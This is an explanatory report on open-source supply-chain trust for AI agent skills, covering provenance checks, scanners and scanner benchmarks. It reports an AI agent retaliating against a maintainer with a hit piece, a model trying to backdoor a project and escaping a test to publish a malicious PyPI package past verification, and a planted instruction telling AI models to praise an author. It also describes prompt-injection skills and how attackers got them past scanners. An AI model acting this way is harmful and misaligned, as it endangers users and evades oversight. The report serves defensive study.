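Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than a year before publishing a release. In 2026, several AI-run accounts began doing similar work on open-source projects much faster.

In February an account called Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. The account described itself as an autonomous AI agent with at least six accepted changes to OpenClaw, and it offered to contribute to other important projects. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that Socket calls this practice reputation farming and warns that such agents could prepare the way for supply-chain attacks.

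No harm followed in the reported case. Socket's analysis, which longform.social reposted, found that the account's changes were harmless, passed human review and improved the projects. The account also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, and attracting customers is a simpler explanation for its interest in a good reputation than planning an attack.

Many people have ordinary reasons to build a record of open-source contributions. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes how a job seeker can ask an AI model to choose projects, find problems in them and submit fixes, without using or caring about the software. Neil, who maintains open-source projects, suspects that a substantial share of recent contributions was made this way. If he is right, it would be hard to tell an attacker's account from the accounts of people who only want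 a job.

Some AI-run accounts have behaved badly without first building a long record. In February an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. A volunteer maintainer rejected it because the project requires a person who understands the code to take part. The agent then published an article attacking his character, as he describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The emails to Lasse Collin also pressured a volunteer, but they supported a contributor whose work he already valued, which gave him a reason to give in that the matplotlib maintainer didn't have.

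In a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to put a backdoor into a real project and used a second identity to vouch for itself, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

The software-monitoring company Datadog also caught malicious contributions from an AI agent. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the company receives nearly 10,000 proposed changes a week across its internal and public projects. An agent that submits harmful code straight away faces reviewers who have no reason to trust it. None of these cases involved an AI-run account that gained release rights through honest work and then abused them. Such an account could still appear, and it would look harmless until it abused those rights.

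Projects have responded by limiting what outsiders can submit. GitHub now lets maintainers restrict proposed changes to people they have already approved. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that this reduces the flood of poor submissions but does little about misplaced trust. The malicious releases of XZ Utils and those spread by Shai-Hulud, a worm that infected npm packages, came from accounts that already had the right to publish. Stricter limits may also make an approved account more valuable to an attacker.

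### How much ten clean releases prove

Bayes' rule is a way to update a probability on new evidence by comparing how likely that evidence would be under each possible explanation. Here the evidence is a series of clean releases, and the explanations are that the publisher is honest or hostile.

As an invented example, suppose 100 out of 10,000 publishers are hostile. Fifty of them are impatient, and each has a 50% chance of exposing itself with every release. The other 50 are patient and publish only clean releases until they attack. The 9,900 honest publishers always publish clean releases.

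After one release, about 25 of the impatient attackers have exposed themselves. That leaves 75 hostile publishers among 9,975 with clean records, or 0.75%. After n clean releases, the chance that a publisher is hostile is:

(0.005 + 0.005 × 0.5ⁿ) ÷ (0.995 + 0.005 × 0.5ⁿ)

| Clean releases | Chance that the publisher is hostile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.75% |
| 3 | 0.56% |
| 5 | 0.52% |
| 10 | 0.50% |
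| 100 | 0.50% |

The first few clean releases halve the risk that a component will turn harmful. After that the risk hardly changes, even between the tenth release and the hundredth, because almost all the impatient attackers have already attacked and the patient ones look exactly like honest publishers.

The result depends heavily on how many attackers are patient. If only 10 of the 100 hostile publishers were patient, ten clean releases would reduce the risk to about 0.1%. If all 100 were, the risk would stay at 1% no matter how long the record grew. Once users insist on ten clean releases, impatient attackers also have a good reason to publish ten before doing anything harmful, so the rule becomes less useful as more people follow it.

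How much clean releases reduce the risk also depends on how closely anyone is watching. A 50% chance of exposure is too high for a registry where a malicious skill can go undetected for months. With a 5% chance per release, ten clean releases would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.8%.

The calculation also leaves out honest publishers who later lose control of their accounts. The first section assumed, for illustration, that 0.5% of publishers are compromised each year. On that assumption, someone who uses components from a publisher with a perfect record would face about as much risk from a takeover in the next year as from a patient attacker. No number of past releases would reduce the takeover risk.

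### How these cases compare with XZ Utils

The XZ attacker, Jia Tan, and the attackers of 2025 and 2026 all relied on credibility they had not fully earned. Jia Tan used the reputation of a trusted project, and the later attackers used well-known names, copied code and other people's stars. In each case, harmless releases came before the harmful one, though the work behind those releases differed greatly.

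| | XZ Utils | postmark-mcp | Paperclip copies on skills.sh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the harmful change | About 28 months | About two days | Six days after listing |
| Basis of trust | Useful work that the maintainer had checked | A known company's name and code | Copied skills and rising install counts |
| Time until public report or removal | 34 days | Eight days | 22 days |

A GitHub history is easier to fake than a record like Jia Tan's, which requires an attacker to do most of the work of a real contributor. *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) reports that attackers faked the stars, forks and development histories of 88 repositories. When researchers at the security company Island asked ChatGPT for the best tools for a certain job, one of the 88 was among its top recommendations. Island could not tell whether the faked history had caused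 the recommendation.

The later attackers also aimed at many targets instead of one. The operators of FakeGit used about 7,600 repositories, and Island measured more than 14 million downloads across the operation. They could lose most of their repositories and still continue, whereas one discovery ended the XZ campaign.

This difference is the best argument for still considering a publisher's reputation. A user who required six months of public work before trusting a publisher would have avoided both postmark-mcp and the Paperclip copies. Russ Cox estimated that two years of an engineer's time for the XZ Utils attack would have cost up to a million dollars. Even at a hundredth of that per repository, 7,600 repositories would have cost an attacker $76 million. Most criminals would have to choose fewer targets or give up.

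A good record is weaker evidence of trustworthiness if an attacker can buy, copy or take it over. A minimum-age rule would do little against someone who reserved package names a year ago, and an attacker who takes over a repository gains its real history with little effort. AI models also make it easier to build a record through useful contributions. The most informative record is therefore one that independent people have examined over a long period, such as changes that several maintainers reviewed, rather than a count of stars, installs or releases.

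Even that kind of record would not have protected XZ Utils users. It is a good reason to prefer one publisher over another when choosing a component, but it doesn't justify skipping checks on the next update. In the example above, a publisher with 100 clean releases is about as likely to be hostile as one with ten, and probably has many more users to harm.

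## Provenance: what pins, signatures and build records prove

A publisher's past releases are weak evidence about the next one, so it helps to check whether the new release is the version somebody examined, who released it, and which source code it came from. Tools exist for each of these checks, and most of the tools work on skills as well as code packages.

### Hashes and pins

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one comma in the travel skill's SKILL.md changes about half of those bits. The user computes the hash of the file they received and compares it with a hash they got earlier or from another source. If the two match, they were, for all practical purposes, computed from identical files.

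The chance that an unrelated file has the same SHA-256 hash is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. An attacker who writes both files can produce many variants of each and look for any two that match, which takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit hash instead of 2ⁿ. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older 160-bit function. This took about 2⁶³ attempts instead of the expected 2⁸⁰, because SHA-1 has a weakness. Most Git repositories still use SHA-1, although Git now checks for this kind of attack.

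Git stores a project as a series of commits, each a snapshot of all its files. A commit's hash covers the files, the author's name, the message and the hashes of the commits just before it. A pin to a commit hash therefore fixes every file in the project and its whole earlier history. A pin to a label such as "v1.4" is weaker because a maintainer can move the label to another commit.

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not where it came from. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* points out that a pinned file can still be an attacker's if the user first fetched it from the wrong place. The hash used for comparison must also be one the attacker couldn't replace along with the file. A hash printed beside the download link gives little protection if the attacker controls the page.

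### Signatures with a long-lived key

A signature ties a hash to a secret key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed that exact file. It gives no information about other files nearby, so TrojanPony could use a validly signed program to load its malware.

A valid signature doesn't prove who signed a file unless the user already knows whose key it is. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Optimized by Otto), Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen audits a later, clean version of XZ Utils. The source archive's hash matched in Debian's copy, XZ's own download and the record signed by Debian's packager. The archive's signature was also valid, and the verification program listed the signer as Lasse Collin, but it warned that nothing showed the key belonged to him. To confirm that it does, a user has to look up the key elsewhere, such as on the project's website, or rely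 on other people who have vouched for it.

Long-lived keys are also awkward to manage, because a maintainer has to keep the private key safe for years and get the public key to every user. If a thief copies the private key, the maintainer has to persuade users to accept a new one, and an impostor would make the same request.

### Sigstore: signing with an account

Sigstore is a free signing service backed by the Open Source Security Foundation. It replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process:

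1. The publisher's program creates a new pair of keys and asks the publisher to log in, for example through GitHub or Google. An automatic build can log in as a particular workflow, meaning a job defined in a particular repository.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that links the account to the public key.
3. The program signs the file and throws the secret key away.
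4. It stores the file's hash, the signature and the certificate in a public log called Rekor. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can alter or remove an entry without leaving evidence.

The certificate is valid for only ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. Users can still check the signature years later because the log records the signing time. An attacker who breaks into the publisher's computer the next day finds no signing key there.

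An attacker who takes over the account itself can get a genuine certificate. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges this and relies on the log to reveal the misuse, since clients reject certificates that aren't in it. But Sigstore doesn't monitor the log for publishers, so a maintainer who never checks it won't notice a release made in their name.

The user also has to know which account to expect. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises projects to publish the signer's identity where only trusted people can change it. The Python Software Foundation, for example, lists the release manager's email address for each signed version of Python. Sigstore concludes that if projects sign their files and nobody checks the signatures, "we are no closer to our goal".

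Since April 2026, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has signed every commit it makes, and GitHub marks those commits as verified. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) explains that signing also lets the agent work in repositories that accept only signed commits, which it previously couldn't do. The signature shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody changed it afterwards, but the agent would also sign a commit it made by following an attacker's hidden instruction.

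### Build records

A build record identifies the source code that went into a file, which a signature from the right publisher does not do. In-toto is an open format for such records. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and gives the type of claim and its details, and the build service or another party signs the statement.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification that sets out how far to trust a build record. Its current version, 1.2, has separate tracks for builds and for source code. SLSA's *Build* defines these levels:

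| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Catches mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
| L3 | The service also keeps builds apart and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Makes changes during the build very difficult |

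Level 3 is most useful against stolen passwords. The attackers who stole publishing access to the Nx packages could upload anything. If users' clients had required a record from Nx's own build service, the attackers would also have had to get their code into the repository or break the build service.

SLSA's source track covers how code enters the repository. Level 2 concerns a reliable history of changes, and Level 3 requires the project to enforce its rules continuously. The repository's owner chooses those rules, so a hostile owner can set weak ones and produce an accurate record of having followed them.

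A component's SLSA level also doesn't cover its dependencies. The travel skill could reach Build L3 while its fare script loads a package that somebody compiled on a laptop. SLSA leaves it to users to check each dependency.

### Reproducible builds and lists of ingredients

Anyone who accepts a build record has to trust the build service. Reproducible builds reduce that dependence by letting two people compile the same source code separately and check that the results are identical, bit for bit. Programmers first have to remove anything that can make honest builds differ, such as a time stamp in the output.

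Reproducible builds are now largely achievable for core packages. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, rebuilt the basic tools of the Linux distribution NixOS at 17 points between 2017 and 2023. XZ was reproducible every time. At 12 of the 17 points, one or two other packages were not reproducible, and these tended to be the same ones for years. However, identical results prove little if both builders used the same compromised compiler.

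Skills are often simpler than this. More than half of those on ClawHub contain only text, so there is nothing to compile, and anyone can compare the published folder with the repository file by file. Compiled files, however, can contain code that is missing from the visible source. In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits describe a test skill with a harmless Python script and a compiled copy that did something extra. They compare it to the XZ backdoor, where the release also differed from the visible source. Recompiling the script and comparing the result with the supplied copy would have exposed the difference. ClawHub avoids the problem by refusing compiled files and archives.

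A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with their versions and often their hashes. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and training data, so either can be used for an AI bill of materials. The list is only a claim by whoever wrote it. SLSA compares it to the label on a food packet, and its own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label believable.

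For a travel skill, a useful list would include the packages behind the fare script, the MCP server's address and the model the author tested with. Few skills on ClawHub come with anything close to this. The list matters most after someone finds a malicious package, because a company can then use it to search for the machines that have that package.

### Checking one skill from start to finish

Suppose a user wants version 1.4 of a travel skill from the repository anareis/fares. A colleague has read the source code at the commit whose hash starts with 4be1, and the user has pinned the release archive to a hash that starts with 9c27. The names and hashes are invented.

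1. **Compute the hash.** The downloaded archive's hash starts with 9c27 and matches the pin in full. If somebody had replaced the archive in the registry, it would differ.
2. **Verify the signature.** The user's program confirms that the signature fits the archive, that Sigstore issued the certificate, and that the public log contains the entry. It also checks that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.
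3. **Match the signer.** The certificate names the release workflow in anareis/fares, which is the signer listed on the project's website. A copy from a lookalike account, ana-reis/fares, would pass the second step and fail here.
4. **Compare the build record with the source.** The record gives the archive's hash, the repository and commit 4be1, and comes from a build service the user accepts. If it gave a different commit, the colleague would have read different code.
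5. **Confirm what is on the disk.** After installation, the program computes the hashes of the installed files and compares them with the files in the verified archive.

The user now has good evidence that the installed files came from the code the colleague read. If the colleague missed an instruction to send passport scans elsewhere, all five steps still succeed.

A client could do most of this automatically, but it needs to be given the expected signer and the reviewed commit. The command in Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* takes both the signer's identity and the login provider that confirmed it. Some projects explain where to find these. For example, Caddy's *Signature Verification* shows how to read the certificate on a release of Caddy, a web server that has used Sigstore since version 2.6.0.

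### Plugin4Shell: four agents that skipped the last step

On 17 September 2026 AIR reported that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI left out the fifth step. These coding agents requested a plugin's pinned commit but never confirmed that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report a normal installation of the pinned version. AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell.

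The attacker needed control of the repository, whether as the plugin's author, through a stolen account or by taking over an abandoned one. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest and its review thorough. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default. A plugin installed months earlier could therefore change without the user doing anything.

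The fix is a single extra check, according to The Next Web. After fetching the plugin, the agent identifies the commit in the folder and stops if it isn't the pinned one. A marketplace can't fully solve the problem for its users because the agent fetches the files on the user's computer.

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June 2026 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
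| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported as of late October |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring it for most users and won't fix it |

The website Digital Matters searched Copilot's release notes on 27 September and found no mention of a fix, and Trent's summary of 26 October reports none either. GitHub could have made the change without announcing it, as Anthropic did in Claude Code 2.1.179, whose release notes list nine other changes. As of 18 September, the flaw also had no entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A company that relies on release notes or that catalogue to decide when to update would have had no reason to update quickly.

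AIR sells a competing marketplace and says that its own customers were not affected, so it had a commercial interest in the story. Other evidence supports its central finding. OpenAI's release notes for Codex describe a change that verifies pinned plugins, and Anthropic confirmed to AIR that it had made its own fix. The number of exposed users is less clear. AIR writes of "millions of agents", which seems to refer to everyone who used these products, but an attacker could reach only people with a plugin whose repository the attacker controlled.

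### XZ Utils against the same checks

Jia Tan was an authorized maintainer by the time of the backdoored release, so several of these checks would have succeeded.

| Check | Result for XZ Utils 5.6.0 |
|---|---|
| Hash | A match, because everyone received the archive that Jia Tan had made |
| Signature with a long-lived key | Valid |
| Sigstore | Also valid, with a public log entry under an account in an invented name |
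| Build record | None for an archive made by hand; a hosted build from the repository would have left the script out |
| Reproducible build | The same malicious library every time from the archive, and a clean one from the repository |
| List of ingredients | The correct name and version |

Comparing the archive with the repository would probably have been the simplest way to catch the attack. It would have revealed the extra script, but not the binary test files, which were in both.

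Kekäläinen tested whether a packager could have noticed the script, and concluded that even a diligent one could not. The archive for the clean version 5.8.1 contains more than 80,000 lines that aren't in the repository, nearly all of them generated by standard build tools. A new build file among such additions was normal for this kind of project. The only visible clue Kekäläinen found was a version number of 30 in the malicious file's first line, where other packages' copies had numbers such as 3 or 5. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) similarly complains that auditing such differences is hard and boring, and that people would do better to spend the time on the source code.

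Malka proposes comparing the compiled results instead. Generated files that don't affect the program cause no differences there, so any difference deserves suspicion. He built the backdoored version 5.6.1 once from the archive and once from the repository. The two libraries were identical because the backdoor activated only on builds for certain distributions, and NixOS was not one of them. When he changed a setting so that the backdoor activated, the library built from the archive was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the clean one, and contained function names that researchers had already traced to the backdoor.

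Debian or Fedora could therefore have caught the attack this way, but the same check on NixOS would have been reassuring. The method also requires a second build. NixOS can't build XZ from the repository at first, because the tools needed for that come in archives that only XZ can unpack. Malka proposes building XZ again from the repository once those tools are available and raising an alarm if the two builds differ.

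*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes Foreman, a program that watches which files each stage of a build opens. The researchers gave it a rule that the compiling stage may not read XZ's folder of test files. When they built the backdoored version, Foreman warned about exactly the two files that contained the malicious code. They wrote the rule knowing how the attack worked, but it is sensible for almost any project because a compiler rarely needs test data. However, if a project's maintainers write the rules, someone in Jia Tan's position could add an exception.

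Language models can also compare one version of a compiled program with the next. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini each summarized the changes between an earlier XZ library and the backdoored one. GPT-5 then judged both sets of summaries malicious, while GPT-5 mini judged GPT-5's malicious and its own harmless. These results are encouraging, but the backdoor had been well known for more than a year, so the models may have recognized it from training.

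### What a hash leaves out

A hash covers only the files that went into it, but much of what an agent does depends on things outside those files. For example, AIR's brand-landingpage skill kept the same hash when the company changed the page the skill linked to.

Web pages can contain instructions for AI models even when nobody is attacking. Kekäläinen's article on XZ contains, near the end, an instruction apparently written for AI models to praise him whenever they mention him, and a request for a small payment in cryptocurrency. An agent sent there to learn about auditing packages would have read both. A skill's author can reduce this risk by including a copy of the documentation in the skill, where the hash covers it, though the copy will go out of date.

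Remote MCP servers are harder to pin, because a user can pin the address but not the code behind it. The client could store a hash of the tool list that the user approved and ask for approval again if the list changes. That would catch a newly poisoned description, but not a server that keeps its descriptions and starts returning false results or copying the emails that pass through it.

The agent and its model also affect what a skill does, as the gap between Gemini CLI and Qwen Code showed. Even a pinned skill that has been tested with one model may behave differently after the model is updated, and users of a hosted model can't compute the model's hash themselves.

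### What the registries check

The checks that Trail of Bits describes at ClawHub and skills.sh cover a skill's content. ClawHub runs two scanning systems and limits file types, and skills.sh uses scanners from three outside companies. None of these checks establishes that the named author released the files. Trail of Bits advises organizations to curate their own collections of skills, pin specific versions and control who can update them.

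The official MCP registry does more to tie a name to its owner. When it opened in September 2025, publishers had to prove control of the GitHub account or web domain that formed part of their server's name. A rule like this would have stopped the postmark-mcp developer from listing the server under Postmark's domain. He could still have listed it under his GitHub account, and users would have had to notice the difference. The registry's check also covers only the name and the listing, not the server's tools.

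The older code registries have gone further with build records. npm began accepting records signed through Sigstore in 2023, and PyPI followed in 2024. These records link a package to the repository and workflow that produced it, but neither registry required them at first. SLSA suggests a stricter rule, under which either the registry at upload or the client at download could reject a package that didn't come from the project's official repository.

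Such habits have spread slowly in Linux distributions. Kekäläinen reports that 93% of Debian's source packages have a repository on Debian's own hosting site, but Debian doesn't require one, and some core packages have none. He knows of no system in Debian that verifies that source archives came from the original projects. He has also seen packagers assemble an archive by hand because that was easier than configuring the automatic download.

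Sigstore can already sign any file, so signing skills wouldn't require new cryptography. But clients have no agreed way to find the expected signer or to handle a missing signature. The Agent Skills format doesn't require authors to name a signer, so a client can't rely on finding one there. If clients only warned about unsigned skills, users would see the warning on most of what they install and probably learn to ignore it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that the catalogue instead check each module's provenance before certifying it and record every signing in a public log.

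### An honest record of a malicious release

Critics object that provenance identifies a publisher without showing that the publisher means well, and the projects behind the tools largely agree. SLSA lists trust in producers among the things it doesn't cover, and gives the example of SpySheriff, a malicious program presented as anti-spyware. Complete records for SpySheriff would have shown that its makers built it as they intended, without revealing that it was malicious.

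According to SLSA, a faithful build partly protects open-source software because malicious behaviour has to appear in the public source code, where others can find it. In postmark-mcp, it would have been one visible line of code. Publishing the source helps only if somebody reads it, and few people read the source of a small package before installing it.

A stronger reply is that provenance makes blame and recall possible. Under SLSA, signed build records are meant to deter people with something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired. The XZ case supports the claim about recall, because Jia Tan's signatures let users separate the suspect releases from Collin's. The signatures didn't help assign blame, because they led to an invented person. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* argues that public signing logs would have made the backdoor much harder to activate covertly.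 That seems doubtful, because Jia Tan signed the releases openly and nobody had a reason to object.

Registries could demand better proof of identity, but they would have to check it well. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had reached the real internet during a security test, registered an account on PyPI and published a malicious package there. According to Trent, the model worked around both email and phone verification. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner.

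Provenance is most valuable against people who pretend to be someone else. Take again the user with components from 40 publishers, each with a 0.5% chance of compromise in a year, and suppose that half of the compromises consist of uploads with stolen passwords that a check of build records would block. The user's yearly risk falls from about 18% to:

1 − 0.9975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.095

The one-half and the 0.5% are both invented figures. The remaining 9.5% comes from attackers who can pass the check, either because they got their code into the real repository or because they owned the repository from the start.

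## Review: scanners, trial runs and human approval

Review is meant to catch what provenance checks would miss, such as an instruction in the travel skill to send passport scans elsewhere. A program can search a component for suspicious patterns, a language model can read it, an agent can try it in a sandbox, or a person can examine and approve it. Registries and companies often combine these methods.

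### Searching for patterns and data flows

The simplest scanners compare a component's text with a list of suspicious items, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. More elaborate ones trace how data moves through the component. In the travel skill, such a scanner would look for a script that reads a passport file, encodes the contents and sends the result to a web address. Each step is common in honest software, but honest software rarely performs all three in a row on the same data.

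Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, built a scanner of this kind and measured what it missed. It runs five tests on each skill and combines them into a score from 0 to 100:

1. Count dangerous commands and references to places where programs keep passwords.
2. Look for text with unusual statistics, which may be encrypted or encoded.
3. Trace data from a sensitive source to an outgoing connection.
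4. Look for unusual combinations of code packages.
5. Compare what the skill claims to do with what its code does.

The scanner raises an alarm at a score of 25 or more. The researchers tested it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones. They made the malicious ones themselves, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. The scanner caught 62.4% of the malicious skills (its recall), and 63.4% of its alarms were correct (its precision).

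The scanner's detection rate varied greatly among the 16 types of attack. It caught 92.9% of the skills that sent data to an outside address. It caught none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files, because they used the same ordinary commands as a legitimate clean-up tool. It caught only five of the 12 prompt injections, and those five contained blocks of code. These rates are rough, since half of the attack types had 12 or fewer samples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker would disguise an attack better than they did.

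The researchers then scanned the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills, without the accompanying scripts, and got 2,414 alarms. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, whose work requires commands that look dangerous.

### Asking a language model to read the component

A language model can judge whether a component's actions fit its stated purpose. Reading a file of passwords makes sense in a password manager but not in a travel skill, and that difference is hard to express as a list of patterns.

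*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MalSkills, a scanner that combines a model with pattern rules. It first picks out sensitive operations in every file, such as reading a key or opening a connection. It then links operations that handle the same data, even across files. Finally, it uses the rules and the model to decide whether the linked operations amount to an attack. In the paper's example, a skill that claims to help with connection problems splits a theft across three files, so that no single file shows it. SKILL.md tells the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to it, and a script uploads it.

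In a test on 100 malicious skills recovered from ClawHub's history and 100 popular harmless ones, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged five harmless ones, for a recall of 92% and a precision of 95%. Removing the model's final judgement raised the number of false alarms from five to 49, while removing the rules for finding sensitive operations reduced the number of malicious skills caught to 27. Results also varied with the choice of model. MalSkills caught 70 malicious skills with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the latter raised 24 false alarms.

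*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for companies that don't want to send private code to an outside model. It uses a small model that runs on the company's own computers. Ordinary programs collect the evidence, and the model infers from SKILL.md what the skill should need to do its job, then checks the evidence against those needs. On SkillTrustBench, a benchmark of 4,506 skills, the scanner's recall was 96.1%, but it fell to 29.2% when the researchers removed the step that infers the skill's purpose.

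### Trying the component in a sandbox

In a trial run, the reviewer installs the component in a sandbox with fake passwords and keys, each containing a unique marker. The reviewer then gives an agent a task that fits the component's description, while monitoring software records the programs it starts, the files it opens and the connections it attempts. If a marker appears in outgoing traffic, the component has probably stolen a credential.

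Trial runs produce firm evidence against malicious code. Guo and colleagues used them to confirm the attacks in their benchmark, MalSkillBench. A typical skill with malicious code left seven matching traces in the system's records. Text-only attacks left none, so a second model judged from the agent's answers whether they had worked.

The result also depends on the agent in the sandbox. Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills with two models and bait credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked a marker in 1 of 150 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. The two models didn't get identical sets of skills, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking them. But they show a problem for reviewers, because an agent that declines the harmful step makes a malicious skill look harmless. Claude mentioned the danger in its output in 69.3% of its runs, a warning that a registry would have missed if it checked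 only for stolen credentials.

A trial run can also end before the harmful code runs. That code may run only on a certain date or operating system, after an action by the user, as in ClawHavoc, or after receiving a command signed with the attacker's key, as in XZ Utils.

Wang and colleagues tested the scanning process that Liu and colleagues had used to find 157 malicious skills in two catalogues. Although the process includes trial runs, it caught only nine of the 100 malicious skills from ClawHub. Its designers built it to measure how common malicious skills were, and its pattern rules discard most skills before any trial run. When Wang and colleagues reran it on 57 of the original 157 skills, it detected only six. Some of the attackers' servers may have disappeared by then, and a skill that can't reach its server may do nothing visible.

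### How the scanners compare

MalSkillBench compares many tools on the same 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Guo and colleagues generated 3,214 of the malicious skills with a language model, collected 703 that attackers had published, and took 27 from the scanners' own test files. The harmless skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub. The table covers ten scanners. The researchers ran two of them, Cisco's and Sentry's, both with and without a language model.

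| Scanner | Method | Precision | Recall | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full | Patterns and a model | 80.5% | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, with a model | Patterns and a model | 71.4% | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Model | 84.6% | 86.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | Patterns | 56.6% | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| LLM Guard | Model | 59.1% | 44.6% | 1,215 |
| Cisco, patterns only | Patterns | 78.5% | 35.6% | 384 |
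| Snyk | Patterns | 93.2% | 28.7% | 82 |
| Sentry, patterns only | Patterns | 67.3% | 28.7% | 548 |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 99.5% | 21.6% | 4 |
| Panguard | Patterns | 76.2% | 18.6% | 229 |
| SkillScan | Patterns | 70.0% | 14.5% | 244 |
| Skill Security Scan | Patterns | 28.5% | 8.7% | 858 |

The scanners that caught the most attacks also flagged hundreds of popular, apparently harmless skills. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, raised only four false alarms but missed nearly four-fifths of the attacks. Its false-alarm count is probably a little low because ClawHub uses VirusTotal to screen its skills, and the harmless samples had already passed ClawHub's screening.

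Prompt injection was the hardest attack for most tools to detect. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those that relied on text. Cisco's patterns caught 46.9% and 18.7%, respectively. Sentry's full scanner was the exception and caught 97.6% of the text attacks.

Tools made for related jobs did not reliably distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues tested five scanners for malicious code packages and six defences against prompt injection. Those with high recall also flagged most of the harmless skills, and one flagged every skill. Pairing a scanner with a prompt-injection defence didn't help much. The researchers think this is because the evidence often lies in the relationship between a skill's purpose, text and code, and each tool was made to examine only part of that.

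### Whether the results carry over to other attacks

A scanner's score depends heavily on the attacks in the test. On the 703 skills that real attackers had published, VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell to 74.0%. Most of the 703 delivered ordinary malware through a fake dependency, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. It caught only three of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways. VirusTotal would be very useful to a registry under attack from a campaign like ClawHavoc, but the registry could learn little from that success about how well VirusTotal would detect the next campaign.

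Ou and colleagues found changes in the other direction. SkillLite's recall was 86.9% on MalSkillBench and 73.7% on the 157 malicious skills from Liu and colleagues. SkillWard's fell from 60.7% to 7.1%, and that of the pattern-only version of NVIDIA's SkillSpector from 47.8% to 15.9%. AI-Infra-Guard's fell by only about four percentage points. One publisher's template accounts for more than half of the 157 skills, so a scanner that misses that template can't have recall above 46%. These figures also aren't comparable with those in the table, because Ou and colleagues used small language models for the scanners that need one.

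Newer tools score better on MalSkillBench, where SkillLite's precision was 94.4%. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) report in *Scan Before You Install* that their own scanner had 98.7% precision and about 91% recall on a sample of 1,000 skills. But the benchmark is public, and developers may unintentionally tune their tools to it. One SkillLite author was also a lead author of MalSkillBench, and another helped collect the 157 skills. Tests by people who worked on neither the tool nor the benchmark would be more convincing.

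### Attackers who can try again

None of these benchmarks includes an attacker who changes a skill until it passes. In June 2026 Trail of Bits tried this against ClawHub's two scanners, the three that skills.sh uses and Cisco's open-source scanner, and got harmful test skills past all of them. Its researchers devised and built three of their four skills in under an hour. The fourth took a few hours because they had to try different wordings to get it past the model reading it.

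Trail of Bits argues that a fixed scanner gives attackers unlimited attempts. An attacker can run a public scanner privately, see what it objects to and revise the skill, without the registry ever seeing the failures. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of new variants, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 22 variants gets through is:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

Real attackers would probably need fewer attempts, because they learn from each rejection. Keeping the rules secret or limiting submissions from each account would slow them down, although attackers can easily create new accounts.

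A scanner that accepts explanations for suspicious code is also easy to mislead, but rejecting them will block legitimate skills. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's own skills for office documents contain a helper script that changes how another program loads its code, which would be alarming in a skill from an unknown author. Cisco's scanner accepted the explanation given in the skill, that some sandboxes require the script, just as it had accepted the false explanation in the researchers' harmful skill.

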